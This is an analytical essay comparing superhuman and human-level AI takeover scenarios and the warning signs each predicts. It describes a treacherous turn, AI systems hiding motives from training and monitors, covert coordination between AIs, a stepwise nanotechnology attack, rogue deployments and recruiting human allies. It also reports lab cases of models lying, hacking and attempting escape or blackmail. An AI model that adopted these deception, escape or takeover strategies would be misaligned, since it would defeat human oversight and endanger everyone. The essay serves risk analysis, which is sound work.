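# Warning signs before an AI takeover: what the human-level and the vastly superhuman accounts predict

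## What are the two accounts of AI takeover, and what counts as a warning?

An AI takeover is an event or series of events in which AI systems permanently remove humanity's control over its own future. None has happened, and researchers disagree about whether one ever will. Those who take the possibility seriously also disagree about how it would happen, which matters because people would have enough warning to act in some versions and might have none in others.

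Most of the worry starts from misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. This differs from misuse, where a person uses an AI system for a harmful end and the system does what that person wants. Developers train a modern system by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing out its aims, so its aims can differ from what they had in mind when they chose the scoring. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users because users rated flattery highly is misaligned in a small way, but it poses no threat to governments. A takeover would also require enough power, in one system or in many acting together, to defeat every attempt at stopping it.

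### The two accounts

In the superhuman account, a system vastly more capable than humanity takes over quickly and without a contest. The best-known short statement of this account is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) to kill everyone. Its central argument is about what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try, the first time anyone runs a system able to defeat humanity. He grants that people can learn a good deal from weaker systems beforehand, but argues that if alignment fails on the first critical try, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake and try again.

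In the human-level account, a very large number of AI systems with roughly human ability could take over by acting together. Holden Karnofsky made this case, also in June 2022, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. Each system in his scenario can do about what a skilled person can do working remotely from a computer. The danger comes from the number of copies, which he puts at several hundred million soon after the first such system exists, and from the money and hardware that many copies could acquire. By "defeat" he means that AI systems would kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of us.

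Someone can accept both accounts. Karnofsky recaps the superhuman argument, expects many readers to find it convincing, and says only that the danger does not depend on it. But the human-level account seems to offer more hope of a warning. Systems about as able as people should make mistakes about as often as people do, so one would expect failed escapes and unfinished thefts, with some of the culprits caught, before anything irreversible. A vastly superhuman system is usually assumed not to make such mistakes. Karnofsky guessed that there would be some warning signs, but he doubted that they would be enough, because in civil wars and revolutions people can go from not fighting to fighting very fast once they see a chance of winning together.

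### Three meanings of "warning shot"

The broadest useful term is "precursor", which means any observable event before a takeover that is evidence about whether one is coming, even if nobody heeds it. A laboratory test in which a system lies to its testers can be a precursor, as can a theft of computing power that nobody traces until later. "Warning shot" is a narrower term, and people who disagree about whether there will be warning shots often have different events in mind.

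In the strong sense, a warning shot is a failed takeover attempt by an AI system. For example, a system about as shrewd as a very able politician might escape its developer's control and seize North Korea before other countries stop it from going further. Such an attempt would leave little doubt about the system's aims.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, gave a weaker definition in 2020, in the discussion beneath his post *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*. He defined a warning shot for a flaw as a case where a deployed system does obvious, real-world harm because of that flaw. Finding deception in a lab test does not count, but a deployed system that acts against its users while actively evading detection does, even if it never comes near to taking over anything. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, has already caused such harm. *Will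 there be warning shots?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes high-profile cases in which it led to psychosis and suicide, and notes that the problem was still there months later, in August 2025. These cases are a warning shot for sycophancy but hardly one for deception, and Hubinger's definition is useful because it requires people to say which flaw they mean. He expected no warning shot for deception by default, because he thought a system that wanted to take over would bide its time.

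The answer to "will there be warning shots?" can be "almost certainly" or "probably not", depending on which events count. Another participant in the same discussion put 90% on something like an AI system embezzling money from a company it runs, 60% on something like a system secretly blowing up a building, and 20% on a system trying and failing to take over the world. These figures are one person's guesses, and they assume that progress is gradual and that developers have not solved the problem by the time systems can do that much damage.

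In the remaining meaning, a warning shot is an event that leads to effective action, whether or not it causes harm. *Warning Shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Sputnik as an example of an event that changed institutions. The satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in 1957, hurt nobody, but the United States reorganised much of its space and science policy in response. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) similarly counts an AI warning shot as successful if an effective response follows, and it splits this test into eight criteria.

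This last meaning is the one policymakers care about, but it is circular. The essay *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* on gwern.net argues that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". If the term just means an event that convinces people, then someone who promises to take a risk seriously after a warning shot has promised to be convinced by whatever convinces them. Nobody can look for such an event, because nobody can recognise it until people have reacted. The essay also points out that in the original military use, a warning shot hits nothing. Hubinger's definition, which requires real harm, does not fit that use.

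A warning shot is a precursor that does real harm or comes close to it, and that people could learn from in time. This definition answers both complaints because it includes near misses and does not depend on how people actually react. The failed seizure of North Korea qualifies if it leaves time to respond, and so does the embezzling company manager. Sputnik does not, even though it led the United States to spend more on science.

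### Seeing it, understanding it, and still having time

"Could learn from in time" means that someone has to notice the event, someone has to work out what it was and why it happened, and there must still be something worth doing about it. Each of these conditions can fail on its own.

The Apollo 1 fire met all of them. It broke out in the cabin during a launch simulation on January 27, 1967, and killed the three crew members. As Yudkowsky and Soares tell it, NASA's engineers understood every component well enough to trace the probable cause to a silver-plated copper wire with worn insulation, close to a cooling line prone to leaks. They also knew the fire was so deadly because the cabin contained pure oxygen and flammable materials, and because nobody could open the hatch without first venting the cabin, using controls behind the flames. The Moon flights were still ahead, so there was time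 to change the design. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon did so.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's AI developers to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad without knowing that mercury is the poison. When a system misbehaves, they say, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside. The developer can still learn something useful, such as exactly what the system did and which change in training makes it do so less often, but lacks a reason to think that the fault will stay fixed in a more capable system. People can also interpret the same event in opposite ways. When Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, threatened its users in 2023, some observers took it as an early sign of systems turning on people. Others, as the gwern.net essay recounts, saw it as an easily patched bug, and soon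 as a joke.

Understanding can also come too late, because action may stop helping well before anything that looks like a takeover. Daniel Kokotajlo makes this point in the title of a post, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, which belongs to the same series as his *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). In Karnofsky's story, for instance, misaligned systems acquire property and servers that humans cannot shut down, and build up strength there before any open conflict. Humans might already have lost by the time that conflict begins. A warning event can also make it harder to respond. A severe pandemic created with AI help would be an enormous shock, but *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* raises the possibility that it would leave governments too busy with the disease to govern AI, while AI development continued at nearly its old pace.

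Warning time is the name for the interval that matters here. Let $t_1$ be the date of the first precursor that could justify action, and $t_2$ the point after which action no longer helps. Then warning time is

$$W = t_2 - t_1.$$

The window $W$ opens at $t_1$, even if nobody notices the event. If people take a time $d$ to notice it, $u$ to agree on what it means and $a$ to carry out a response, the response comes in time only when $d + u + a < W$. Suppose the first real precursor comes two years before the point of no return. If it goes unnoticed for three months and experts argue about it for another fifteen, six months are left to pass a law, build an inspectorate or shut something down. Earlier detection and faster diagnosis leave more of $W$ for the response, but they don't lengthen $W$.

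Even a warning that satisfies the inequality on paper may not lead to action. Biosecurity experts had worried for years before COVID-19 about laboratory leaks and about research that makes viruses more dangerous. Nobody has settled whether a leak started the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a remote chance that one did should have been enough to end the riskiest work, and they report that in August 2025 such research continued largely unrestricted around the world. Most governments left the research alone, even though people had seen the pandemic, understood that a leak might have caused it, and had time to act.

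### How capable the systems are, and how fast they got there

Warning time depends heavily on how quickly AI systems reach the level of capability at which they take over. The two accounts differ about what that level is, but neither covers how quickly systems reach it. The consolation in the human-level account rests on treating these as the same question.

People can easily merge the idea that AI will become vastly superhuman with the idea that it will do so quickly, because examples often show both. The opening item of *AGI Ruin* is about AlphaZero, a game-playing program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. But the argument about the first critical try depends only on how capable systems become. If they took thirty years to become vastly superhuman, there would still be a first time that somebody ran one capable of taking over,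 and no second attempt after a failure. People would, however, have had thirty years of weaker systems to study and be frightened by.

The human-level account can also involve sudden change, although its name suggests a slow, familiar world in which AI systems join the workforce a few at a time. In Karnofsky's story, the computing power that trained the first human-level system is enough to run several hundred million copies of it. The number of copies could therefore go from zero to the population of a large country about as fast as the system's owner can start them. This jump could happen even though AI ability might have risen slowly for years.

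Gradual progress can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. The post describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI systems go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. This path has no sudden leap, but it would give a legislature only one or two sessions to respond.

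A crude way to keep the questions apart is to think of the number of visible failures as a rate multiplied by a duration. The rate is how often systems fail in ways that people notice, and more numerous, clumsier systems plausibly push it up. The duration is how long systems remain capable enough to fail alarmingly and too weak to win, and that depends on the speed of the rise. The four combinations look like this:

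| | Slow rise | Fast rise |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover at roughly human level | Years of capable, fallible systems in wide use; many possible failures and time to study them | Weak systems one year, a huge human-level population the next; failures may be frequent, but they crowd into a few months |
| Takeover at vastly superhuman level | Years of intermediate systems, including a long spell near human level; many possible failures before the end, none in the final strike | Little to observe at any stage, and no contest at the end |

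A slow rise to vastly superhuman ability (bottom left) could give more warning than a fast rise to human level (top right). For example, the slow rise might include six years in which systems are dangerous but beatable, with two serious visible failures a year, while the fast rise might include six months of such systems, with failures at five times that rate. The slow path would then produce twelve failures and the fast path five, and the warning period would be twelve times as long on the slow path. If noticing, agreeing and responding take two years in total, people on the slow path could go through that cycle three times, while people on the fast path could not complete it once.

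The numbers are invented, and the multiplication assumes that systems keep failing visibly. A system that understood its situation might stop failing visibly long before it could take over, and a long period would then produce far fewer warnings than the multiplication suggests.

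## What would we see before a takeover by a vastly superhuman AI?

If the superhuman account is right, people would see nothing alarming from the system that takes over until it had already won. They could still see plenty of warning signs from the weaker systems before it, and most serious disagreement about the account is over how many they would see.

### Why the winning system would look harmless

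The argument starts from a system whose aims conflict with human interests. The usual example, which also appears in *AGI Ruin*, is a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that cares only about producing as many paperclips as possible. It would threaten people without hating them, because human bodies contain atoms that it could turn into paperclips. Yudkowsky argues that systems with very different final aims would share many intermediate ones, such as gaining resources. Alignment researchers call this instrumental convergence. One such intermediate aim is to show no sign of misalignment until a first open attack would almost certainly succeed.

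Whether a system can manage this depends on how well it predicts people. Suppose it considers copying itself onto a rented server. If it had the foresight of a careless employee, it might try, and its developer might find the copy and delete it. If it could foresee the developer checking the traffic logs, it would drop the plan and look for one that would survive the check. Failed escapes come from misjudging what people will notice and how they will respond, so they should get rarer as systems get better at predicting people.

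The system's predictions can be imperfect as long as it knows how far to trust them and holds back when it is unsure. If it attacks only when it puts its chance of winning at 99% or more, and its estimates are accurate, at most one attack in a hundred will fail. If it is willing to attack at 60%, up to forty could fail. The superhuman account assumes a threshold close to certainty, which makes sense only if the system loses little by waiting.

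The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the resulting pattern the treacherous turn: a weak system cooperates, and cooperates better as it gets smarter, until it is strong enough to strike without warning. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagines the years before such a strike. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires on civilians. Investigators trace both to errors of judgment by the AI, so engineers build smarter systems, which have fewer accidents. People conclude that smarter AI is safer, which is true for a long time. A research team then tests a much more general system in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), finds that its behaviour improves as it gets smarter, and lets it out. By then, anyone who objects is associated with repeated failed predictions of disaster.

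There are plenty of incidents in Bostrom's story, but they point the wrong way. A falling accident rate is what people would see if AI were becoming safe, and also what they would see before a treacherous turn. Good test results have the same weakness. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new system is misaligned and hiding it. Suppose also that an aligned system would pass the sandbox test 99% of the time, and a misaligned system that was hiding its aims would pass 98% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the system is misaligned is

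$$\frac{0.98 \times 0.2}{0.98 \times 0.2 + 0.99 \times 0.8} \approx 0.198.$$

A test for misalignment helps only to the extent that a misaligned system is less likely to pass it than an aligned one. On the superhuman account, that difference shrinks as systems improve, so a developer learns almost nothing when a vastly superhuman system passes.

An AI system can make a treacherous turn without having plotted it from the start. Bostrom describes a system whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first, the only way to do that is to be useful and pleasant and to earn money. Later, the system becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Until it has that idea, it isn't deceiving anyone, so even a perfect lie detector would find nothing. If it is still too weak to get its way when it has the idea, it hides the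 idea until nobody can resist.

In another of his variants, even visible failures are hard to interpret. A system might not mind being shut down if it expected its programmers to give the next system a similar goal. It could then malfunction on purpose so that the engineers would believe they had learned something important and trust its successor more. This is speculative, and the system would need to understand its developers very well. But an apparent warning shot, followed by an apparently successful repair, could be part of the deception.

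### How it could win without a contest

An AI that hid its plans might still have to fight a long war once it acted openly. AI systems run on chips in data centres, and people build the chips and keep the power on. A system that depended on this work would have to keep people cooperating or replace them gradually, and either would give them time to notice.

The second item of *AGI Ruin* is meant to close this gap. It claims that a system with sufficiently high cognitive ability, given even a moderately wide channel for affecting the world, would not find it hard to reach overpowering capabilities that do not depend on human infrastructure. Yudkowsky's usual example is nanotechnology:

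1. The system gets access to the internet.
2. It emails DNA sequences to some of the many companies that make proteins to order and ship them to customers.
3. It bribes or persuades someone who has no idea that an AI is involved to mix the proteins in a beaker.
4. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds more advanced machinery.
5. That machinery makes artificial bacteria that run on sunlight and build copies of themselves from elements in the air.
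6. The bacteria spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's bloodstreams and release their poison, or whatever else kills, on a timer.

Very little of this would be visible. A company would see one more order, and the person with the beaker would see an odd but well-paid job. Between the first step and the last, the system would be in what might be called a partial escape, where it had got past the limits set for it but people could still shut it down. They would have no reason to do so, because they wouldn't know it had got past those limits. Yudkowsky compares the end to everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second.

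He presents the example as a lower bound on what such a system could do, so refuting one step would not refute the general claim. He also notes that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, and that they became quieter after AlphaFold 2, an AI program that predicts protein shapes. That is a fair point about one step, but designing proteins that assemble themselves into a factory is a much harder problem, and nobody has built anything like the machinery he describes.

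How much early warning we would get depends mostly on how much experimenting the system would need to do. Human engineers rarely get a new machine right without building many that fail. If the system needed five hundred rounds of trial and error in real laboratories, there would be five hundred sets of orders and payments, some puzzled technicians and perhaps a few accidents. If it needed only one or two, there would be almost nothing to find. Yudkowsky expects systems much smarter than humans to learn from far less evidence than humans need, but how much less is unknown, and some facts about chemistry may be impossible to learn without experiments.

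People might also see the preparations and not recognise them. Yudkowsky compares this to showing the full design of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century. They could not tell that cold air would come out, because the design relies on physical laws they don't know. A biosecurity inspector who read the protein order might likewise be unable to tell what the proteins would do.

Economic statistics would not help either. In an exchange with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky said he mainly expected economic growth to stay at 5% a year until everybody died in three seconds.

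The last items on alignment in *AGI Ruin* are pessimistic that several superhuman systems would expose each other, or that people would catch them conspiring. Suppose developers ask a system that wants to fill the universe with staples to design nanomachines, and ask another that wants paperclips to check the designs. If the checker can verify how the designer makes decisions, the designer can commit itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets the designs through. They never need to exchange a message that a human could intercept. Yudkowsky says that this kind of deal is beyond human-level systems. Christiano doubts that it will matter for early AI systems of any kind, because their inner workings will be messy and they will have to judge each other by behaviour, much as people do.

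### What the predecessors would show

Yudkowsky and Soares state the central prediction in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*: "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." They add that any AI disaster that could serve as a warning would almost have to come from a much less capable system.

This leaves room for many precursors, and according to the supplement, several have already happened. Its examples include o1, an OpenAI system that won a computer-security contest by hacking, and a later variant that lied to researchers and tried to overwrite the stored parameters of its successor. Systems in laboratory tests have also attempted blackmail and tried to escape the servers they ran on. *The Lemoine Effect*, another page of the supplement, cites Microsoft's earlier Bing chatbot, which wrote about engineering deadly viruses and gaining nuclear access codes. The superhuman account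 allows for failures like these, so they don't refute it, but they are only weak evidence for it because the human-level account allows for them too.

In the vastly superhuman account, the AI's weaker predecessors probably won't do anything unambiguously alarming while they are still weak enough to be safe. On this account, danger doesn't grow in proportion to ability, though people tend to assume it does. A system a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to being hominids didn't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. The early signs are more likely to be small and easy to explain away. For example, a system might try to escape in a small fraction of runs of a contrived test, and perhaps only because it was playing a role.

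*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* uses a nuclear reaction to show how a small change in a cause can make a huge difference to the outcome. Suppose that each neutron in a lump of uranium produces $k$ new neutrons on average. A single neutron then leads to about $k^n$ neutrons in the $n$th generation. After a thousand generations, $k = 0.99$ gives about 0.00004, so the reaction has died out, while $k = 1.01$ gives about 21,000. An observer who saw only reactions with $k$ below 1 would see them all die out. The AI equivalent might be the point at which systems can build smarter systems, which then build even smarter ones.

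The authors also point to the human brain, which has much the same layout as a chimpanzee's and is three or four times larger. They note that AI systems grow by that factor quickly. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, four years later, was 1.8 trillion. But that thousandfold increase amounts to five fourfold increases in a row, and none of them produced anything like the gap between chimpanzees and humans. The authors accept that nobody knows where a threshold might be, or what would trigger it. They think AI will probably cross one, but say their conclusion about extinction holds whether AI improves quickly or slowly.

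They also describe a case that softens the claim about warning shots. They imagine an international coalition that monitors its AI closely but slips up, so that a system gets smarter than its engineers expected and very nearly escapes. They say people could perhaps learn from that, but they call this world a fantasy because no such coalition exists. Still, if a system can very nearly escape, then one that is close to being able to escape can misjudge its chances. The prediction of no warning shots is strongest for systems far beyond human ability and weaker for the first one that might be able to take over.

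### Would weaker systems change the world first?

Christiano replied to *AGI Ruin* in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a list of nineteen agreements and twenty-seven disagreements. His second disagreement is about whether a single failure would lead to sudden defeat. He thinks it would if someone were magically handed an extraordinarily powerful AI and failed to align it. In reality, he says, by the time any system can easily defeat humanity with nanotechnology, other systems will either have killed people in more boring ways or have radically advanced human research. He expects AI to improve itself by doing research and development much as people do, and to get better at it gradually.

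He accepts much of the rest. He thinks there is a good chance of an abrupt coup in which AI systems permanently disempower humans, who would have little opportunity to resist. He also thinks AI will probably go from having a large impact on the world to making it unrecognisable within years rather than decades, and possibly within months.

The two halves of his prediction imply different things about warning signs. If weaker systems kill everyone in more boring ways, humanity loses earlier and to a less capable opponent. That is more hopeful only if such opponents are also more likely to fail first. If weaker systems transform research instead, people will see enormous changes, and the forecast of ordinary growth up to the last three seconds will be wrong. People who saw AI design drugs or run laboratories would learn that very powerful systems were close, but little about what those systems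 were aiming at.

The best reply to Christiano is that impressive systems will come before the first dangerous one, but people won't be able to tell which of them is the last. One commenter on his post argued that the systems just before the dangerous one may look no more ominous than earlier advances did. Nobody knows which ability will be decisive, and particular abilities sometimes improve in jumps. For example, a system might be a superb chemist but a mediocre hacker for a year, until an update that looks to its users like another good release makes it a superb hacker too.

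Another commenter suggested that the dangerous system might come from a less celebrated line of research, on systems that learn a model of their surroundings and use it to plan. He thought such systems might become world-threatening a couple of years after becoming the field's main focus, or immediately if they performed poorly until one team fixed their flaws. This reply was stronger in 2022 than it is now, because the leading systems since then have mostly developed from language models, though a new design could still overtake them.

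Christiano also hopes that aligned AI systems will take opportunities that a misaligned one could otherwise use to grow. The same commenter doubted that people would let them. If the only good defence against hostile nanomachines were to release defensive ones that spread across borders and harmed wildlife, the owners of an aligned system would probably refuse. Such harms would not deter a misaligned system from attacking. So even a world that AI had already transformed could be poorly defended.

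On balance, Christiano's account of what the world will look like before a takeover is more convincing. *If Anyone Builds It* itself cites measurements by the organisation METR, which found that the length of tasks AI systems can complete has grown roughly exponentially for several years. If that trend continues, people should expect to live among very capable systems before an overwhelmingly capable one appears. Christiano's objection gives much less reason to think that the overwhelmingly capable system would reveal itself.

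### Would training expose a system that held back?

The third disagreement is about whether a system could hide its abilities. *AGI Ruin* warns that a system that understands its situation can deceive people about how smart it is. Christiano answers that developers constantly train systems to do impressive things, and that training will weed out any system that holds back. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts a system's parameters to improve its score. Suppose a system could solve 90% of a set of engineering problems but solves only 60% to seem unthreatening. Any adjustment that makes it try a little harder raises its score, so training keeps the adjustment, and over many rounds the pretence should disappear. Christiano concludes that before any system can develop molecular nanotechnology, people will definitely have seen systems do something slightly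 less impressive.

One commenter pointed out that training can fail to draw out abilities that a system hides. Trial-and-error training can reinforce only what a system tries, so if the system never showed its best work, training could not reinforce it. Hiding ability this consistently would be very hard, and it would not help where trainers supply the correct answer and adjust the system towards it.

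A stronger reply relies on Christiano's concession that, beyond some level of capability, systems with a very wide range of motives would all score well in training, because scoring well is how a system keeps its influence over the world. Training therefore pushes a system to demonstrate its abilities but puts very little pressure on it to reveal its motives. A misaligned system could solve all the engineering problems, earn its developer's trust and hide only its intentions.

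If this reply is right, a treacherous turn is still possible but would be less surprising. If Christiano is right about training, people will have a fair idea of how capable the final system is, and can be cautious because of that capability even if the system has never misbehaved. He also thinks researchers can study deception in weaker systems before it becomes lethal, although *AGI Ruin* counters that some problems will appear only in stronger systems.

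The final system gives no warning in time to act, because its first recognisable sign is the attack itself. Any useful warning has to come from earlier systems, and the superhuman account makes much looser predictions about them.

| | Final system | Predecessors |
|---|---|---|
| Failed escapes | Almost none, because it makes only attempts that it expects to succeed | Likely, because weaker systems misjudge what people will notice; rarer as systems improve |
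| Partial escapes | Probably one, during its preparations, which nobody notices | Likely, but mostly small and easy to explain away |
| Visible coordination | None; superhuman systems could reach agreements without readable messages | Possible, because weaker systems would have to communicate in ways that people might intercept |
| Capability jumps | Probably one shortly before the end; people may see the new abilities but not the aims behind them | Possible in particular skills; major advances in research beforehand if Christiano is right |
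| Time from first sign to defeat | Seconds, in Yudkowsky's telling | Anything from months to decades, depending on how fast AI improves |

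## What would we see before a takeover by many human-level AIs?

If the human-level account is right, people would see AI systems at work almost everywhere before a takeover, and they would catch some of those systems lying or stealing. But they would see most of the same things if AI were simply a very successful product with some bugs.

Karnofsky's argument on Cold Takes assumes, without trying to prove it there, that people for some reason keep building AI systems that have human-like research and planning abilities and work together to overthrow humanity. He thinks these systems could win, for the same reason that we should worry if a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. His predictions therefore cover what hostile systems would do, but not how likely people are to build them.

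### How many AIs could there be?

Karnofsky's several hundred million copies follow from the gap between the cost of training a system and the much lower cost of running it. He bases his figures on the researcher Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing such a system would need. He assumes that training takes $10^{30}$ arithmetical operations and that each copy needs $10^{14}$ operations a second to run. If the developer spent as much computing again on running copies, it would get

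$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds of work}.$$

A year has about $3.15 \times 10^7$ seconds, so this is about 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies running for a year. Karnofsky puts the world's working-age population at about 5 billion, so the copies would equal about 6% of it (he gives a range of 5 to 10%). There would be more than a thousand copies for every Google employee and more than a hundred for every member of the American armed forces, including reserves.

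Comparing the number of copies with the number of human workers understates how much labour the copies could do. A copy that runs all week works 168 hours, compared with 40 for a full-time employee, so 300 million copies would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion employees. The number of copies that could run at once also depends on how quickly the developer trained the system. Hardware that took a year to train it could run 300 million copies at once, but hardware powerful enough to train it in 100 days could run more than a billion.

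Karnofsky thinks the population of AI copies could quickly grow to billions, because copies that can do skilled work could earn money to rent more hardware and could find ways to run more copies on the same hardware. Some readers asked whether a developer that had spent its whole budget on training could afford to run any copies. One answer was that investors who had paid for a speculative project would probably pay at least as much again once it had worked.

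These are assumptions from 2022 about a system that he imagined arriving around 2036, and the result depends heavily on how much computing each copy needs. If each copy needed a thousand times as much, the first population would be about 300,000. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses several methods and concludes that the first population would probably be between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions, with most methods giving figures towards the upper end. The lowest figures come from assuming that running costs rise in proportion to training costs, which the essay describes as the hardest assumption to justify. Assuming that the cost of each word of output stays flat gives much higher figures.

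Far fewer AIs are running today. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported that about 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). Karnofsky's example has ten thousand times as many.

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents the world's new AI chips could run. They projected shipments from 2025 through 2027 of the memory that AI chips need, worked out how many top-end Nvidia chips that memory would allow, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. The hardware could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable systems, or about 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper one. So the world's new chips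 could soon run roughly as many agents as Karnofsky imagined for a single developer, if there are data centres to house them. Li also found, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year while the stock of computing power grew only 2.6 times.

Today's agents are not human-level workers, though. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which Epoch gave six systems, including the top two on its capabilities index, real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee. The chips for Karnofsky's population may therefore exist before human-level systems do, in which case there would already be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies of the first such system.

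A large population of AIs may also be less powerful than its size suggests. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues from experiments with groups of agents that adding agents helps solve many problems faster but helps much less with harder problems. This is a good reason to doubt that 300 million copies could quickly invent a decisive weapon. It is a weaker objection to the rest of Karnofsky's story, because earning money, looking for security holes and recruiting people can easily be split into millions of separate tasks.

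### From wide use to open conflict

Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AI numerous and powerful, because it is profitable. In his scenario, the first developer runs huge numbers of copies of its AI to do research and make money. Other organisations then let AI systems take part in their decisions, and perhaps control cars, robots and military drones.

Outsiders could follow much of this. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens (fragments of words) in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI systems, while people used 1.4 trillion. More than 85% of the agents' tokens were text they were rereading, so the figure overstates how much they do. Agent use is also concentrated in software development, which The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software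 development but barely exist anywhere else* reports accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through Anthropic's public interface.

Outsiders can't infer AI agents' aims from the number of agents. In Karnofsky's scenario, hostile systems mostly behave well while their numbers grow, so people would see good service and rising sales whether or not the systems were hostile. Even developers have a limited view. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how little anyone knows about the ways people use agents in the real world.

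Karnofsky imagines that during this period people catch some systems trying to steal, lie or exploit security holes because of bugs and other unusual conditions. If one copy in a million made a visible attempt each year, 300 million copies would make 300 attempts a year. The large number of copies is the best reason to expect more warnings on the human-level account than on the superhuman one. But each attempt would look like a fault in one product, and in his story the world goes on using AI.

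Reviewers might also struggle to find the serious cases. Raj reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and that its monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. Anthropic's monitoring also flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human. At the same rates, a population ten thousand times larger would produce a billion flagged transcripts a week, and half a million would reach people. Reviewers could easily miss a real attempt at theft among them. AI reviewers could read more of the transcripts, but in this scenario they might side with the AIs attempting the takeover.

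Hostile systems would also want people who can sign leases and open bank accounts. Karnofsky says they could recruit these people through deception, blackmail, threats, or sincere promises of better treatment once AI is in charge. The systems could give an ally a valuable invention or trading strategy and ask the ally to buy property and rent servers in return. Investigators might notice a new firm with odd profits and a large computing bill, but finance has many such firms, and the firm's legal documents would name a human owner.

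The best warning at this stage would come from an ally who talked. If each ally who knows the truth has a 1% chance of going to the police, the chance that at least one does so is about 39% with 50 such allies and over 99% with 500. The systems would therefore do better to have a few informed allies and many who believe they work for an ordinary start-up and so have nothing to report.

Money and allies would not protect the systems from being switched off. If most of their servers were in a few places, people who realised what was happening could attack those places or cut the power. Karnofsky thinks the systems would need an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could safely run servers and factories. Allies might buy one. Alternatively, systems that found security holes in a company's network could fake the records so that they appeared to managers to be working on profitable projects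 while using the server farm for their own plans. This would be a rogue deployment, in which AI systems run persistently on someone's computers without authorisation or oversight.

A headquarters would leave physical traces. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and needed over 10 gigawatts of power. An H100 can perform roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second, so by Karnofsky's figure for the computation each copy needs, it could run at most about ten copies. A million copies would then need 100,000 chips and about 70 megawatts. An electricity company would notice a new customer of that size, but the customer would look like an ordinary large data centre. A rogue deployment inside a developer's own buildings might not even increase the developer's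 electricity use.

Later, the headquarters might become obvious. Karnofsky thinks it could become clear that the AIs there wanted autonomy, were gathering resources and had done some unethical things, while the full scale of the threat stayed unclear. By then the headquarters might have enough weapons and human friends to make governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. An obvious headquarters would be the clearest sign before the fighting started, but it might come too late for action to help.

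Once the headquarters was strong enough, AI systems around the world would side with it openly. By then, it might have built large numbers of military robots, developed biological weapons, or broken into enough computer systems to disable most other people's equipment. People could shut down any system they caught helping, but they would then lose their own servers and robots just when they needed them. This would clearly not be a software fault, but it would be too late to learn from it.

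### What if people built only a few?

Karnofsky thinks that restricting human-level AI to a tiny share of the world's computing power would in many ways be more dangerous than not restricting it. He describes such a world in the words of the researcher Carl Shulman, as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Anyone who could rent a lot of computing power could create a lot of AIs, and a single escaped system would have little competition for server space.

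A human-level AI could start by hacking enough servers to run a few copies of itself. The copies would recruit allies, make money and rent more servers. Outsiders might see a break-in and, some time later, a group of people renting computers to run trading strategies, with little reason to connect the two.

Suppose there are ten copies at first and the number doubles every month. After a year there would be about 40,000, which would fit on about 4,000 H100s by the estimate above. That is a large order for a new firm, but it would hardly look suspicious. Less than a year later there would be 100 million copies, which would need 10 million H100s. That is two-thirds of the world total that The Decoder reported, and too many to hide. The operation would therefore become conspicuous only in the last few months.

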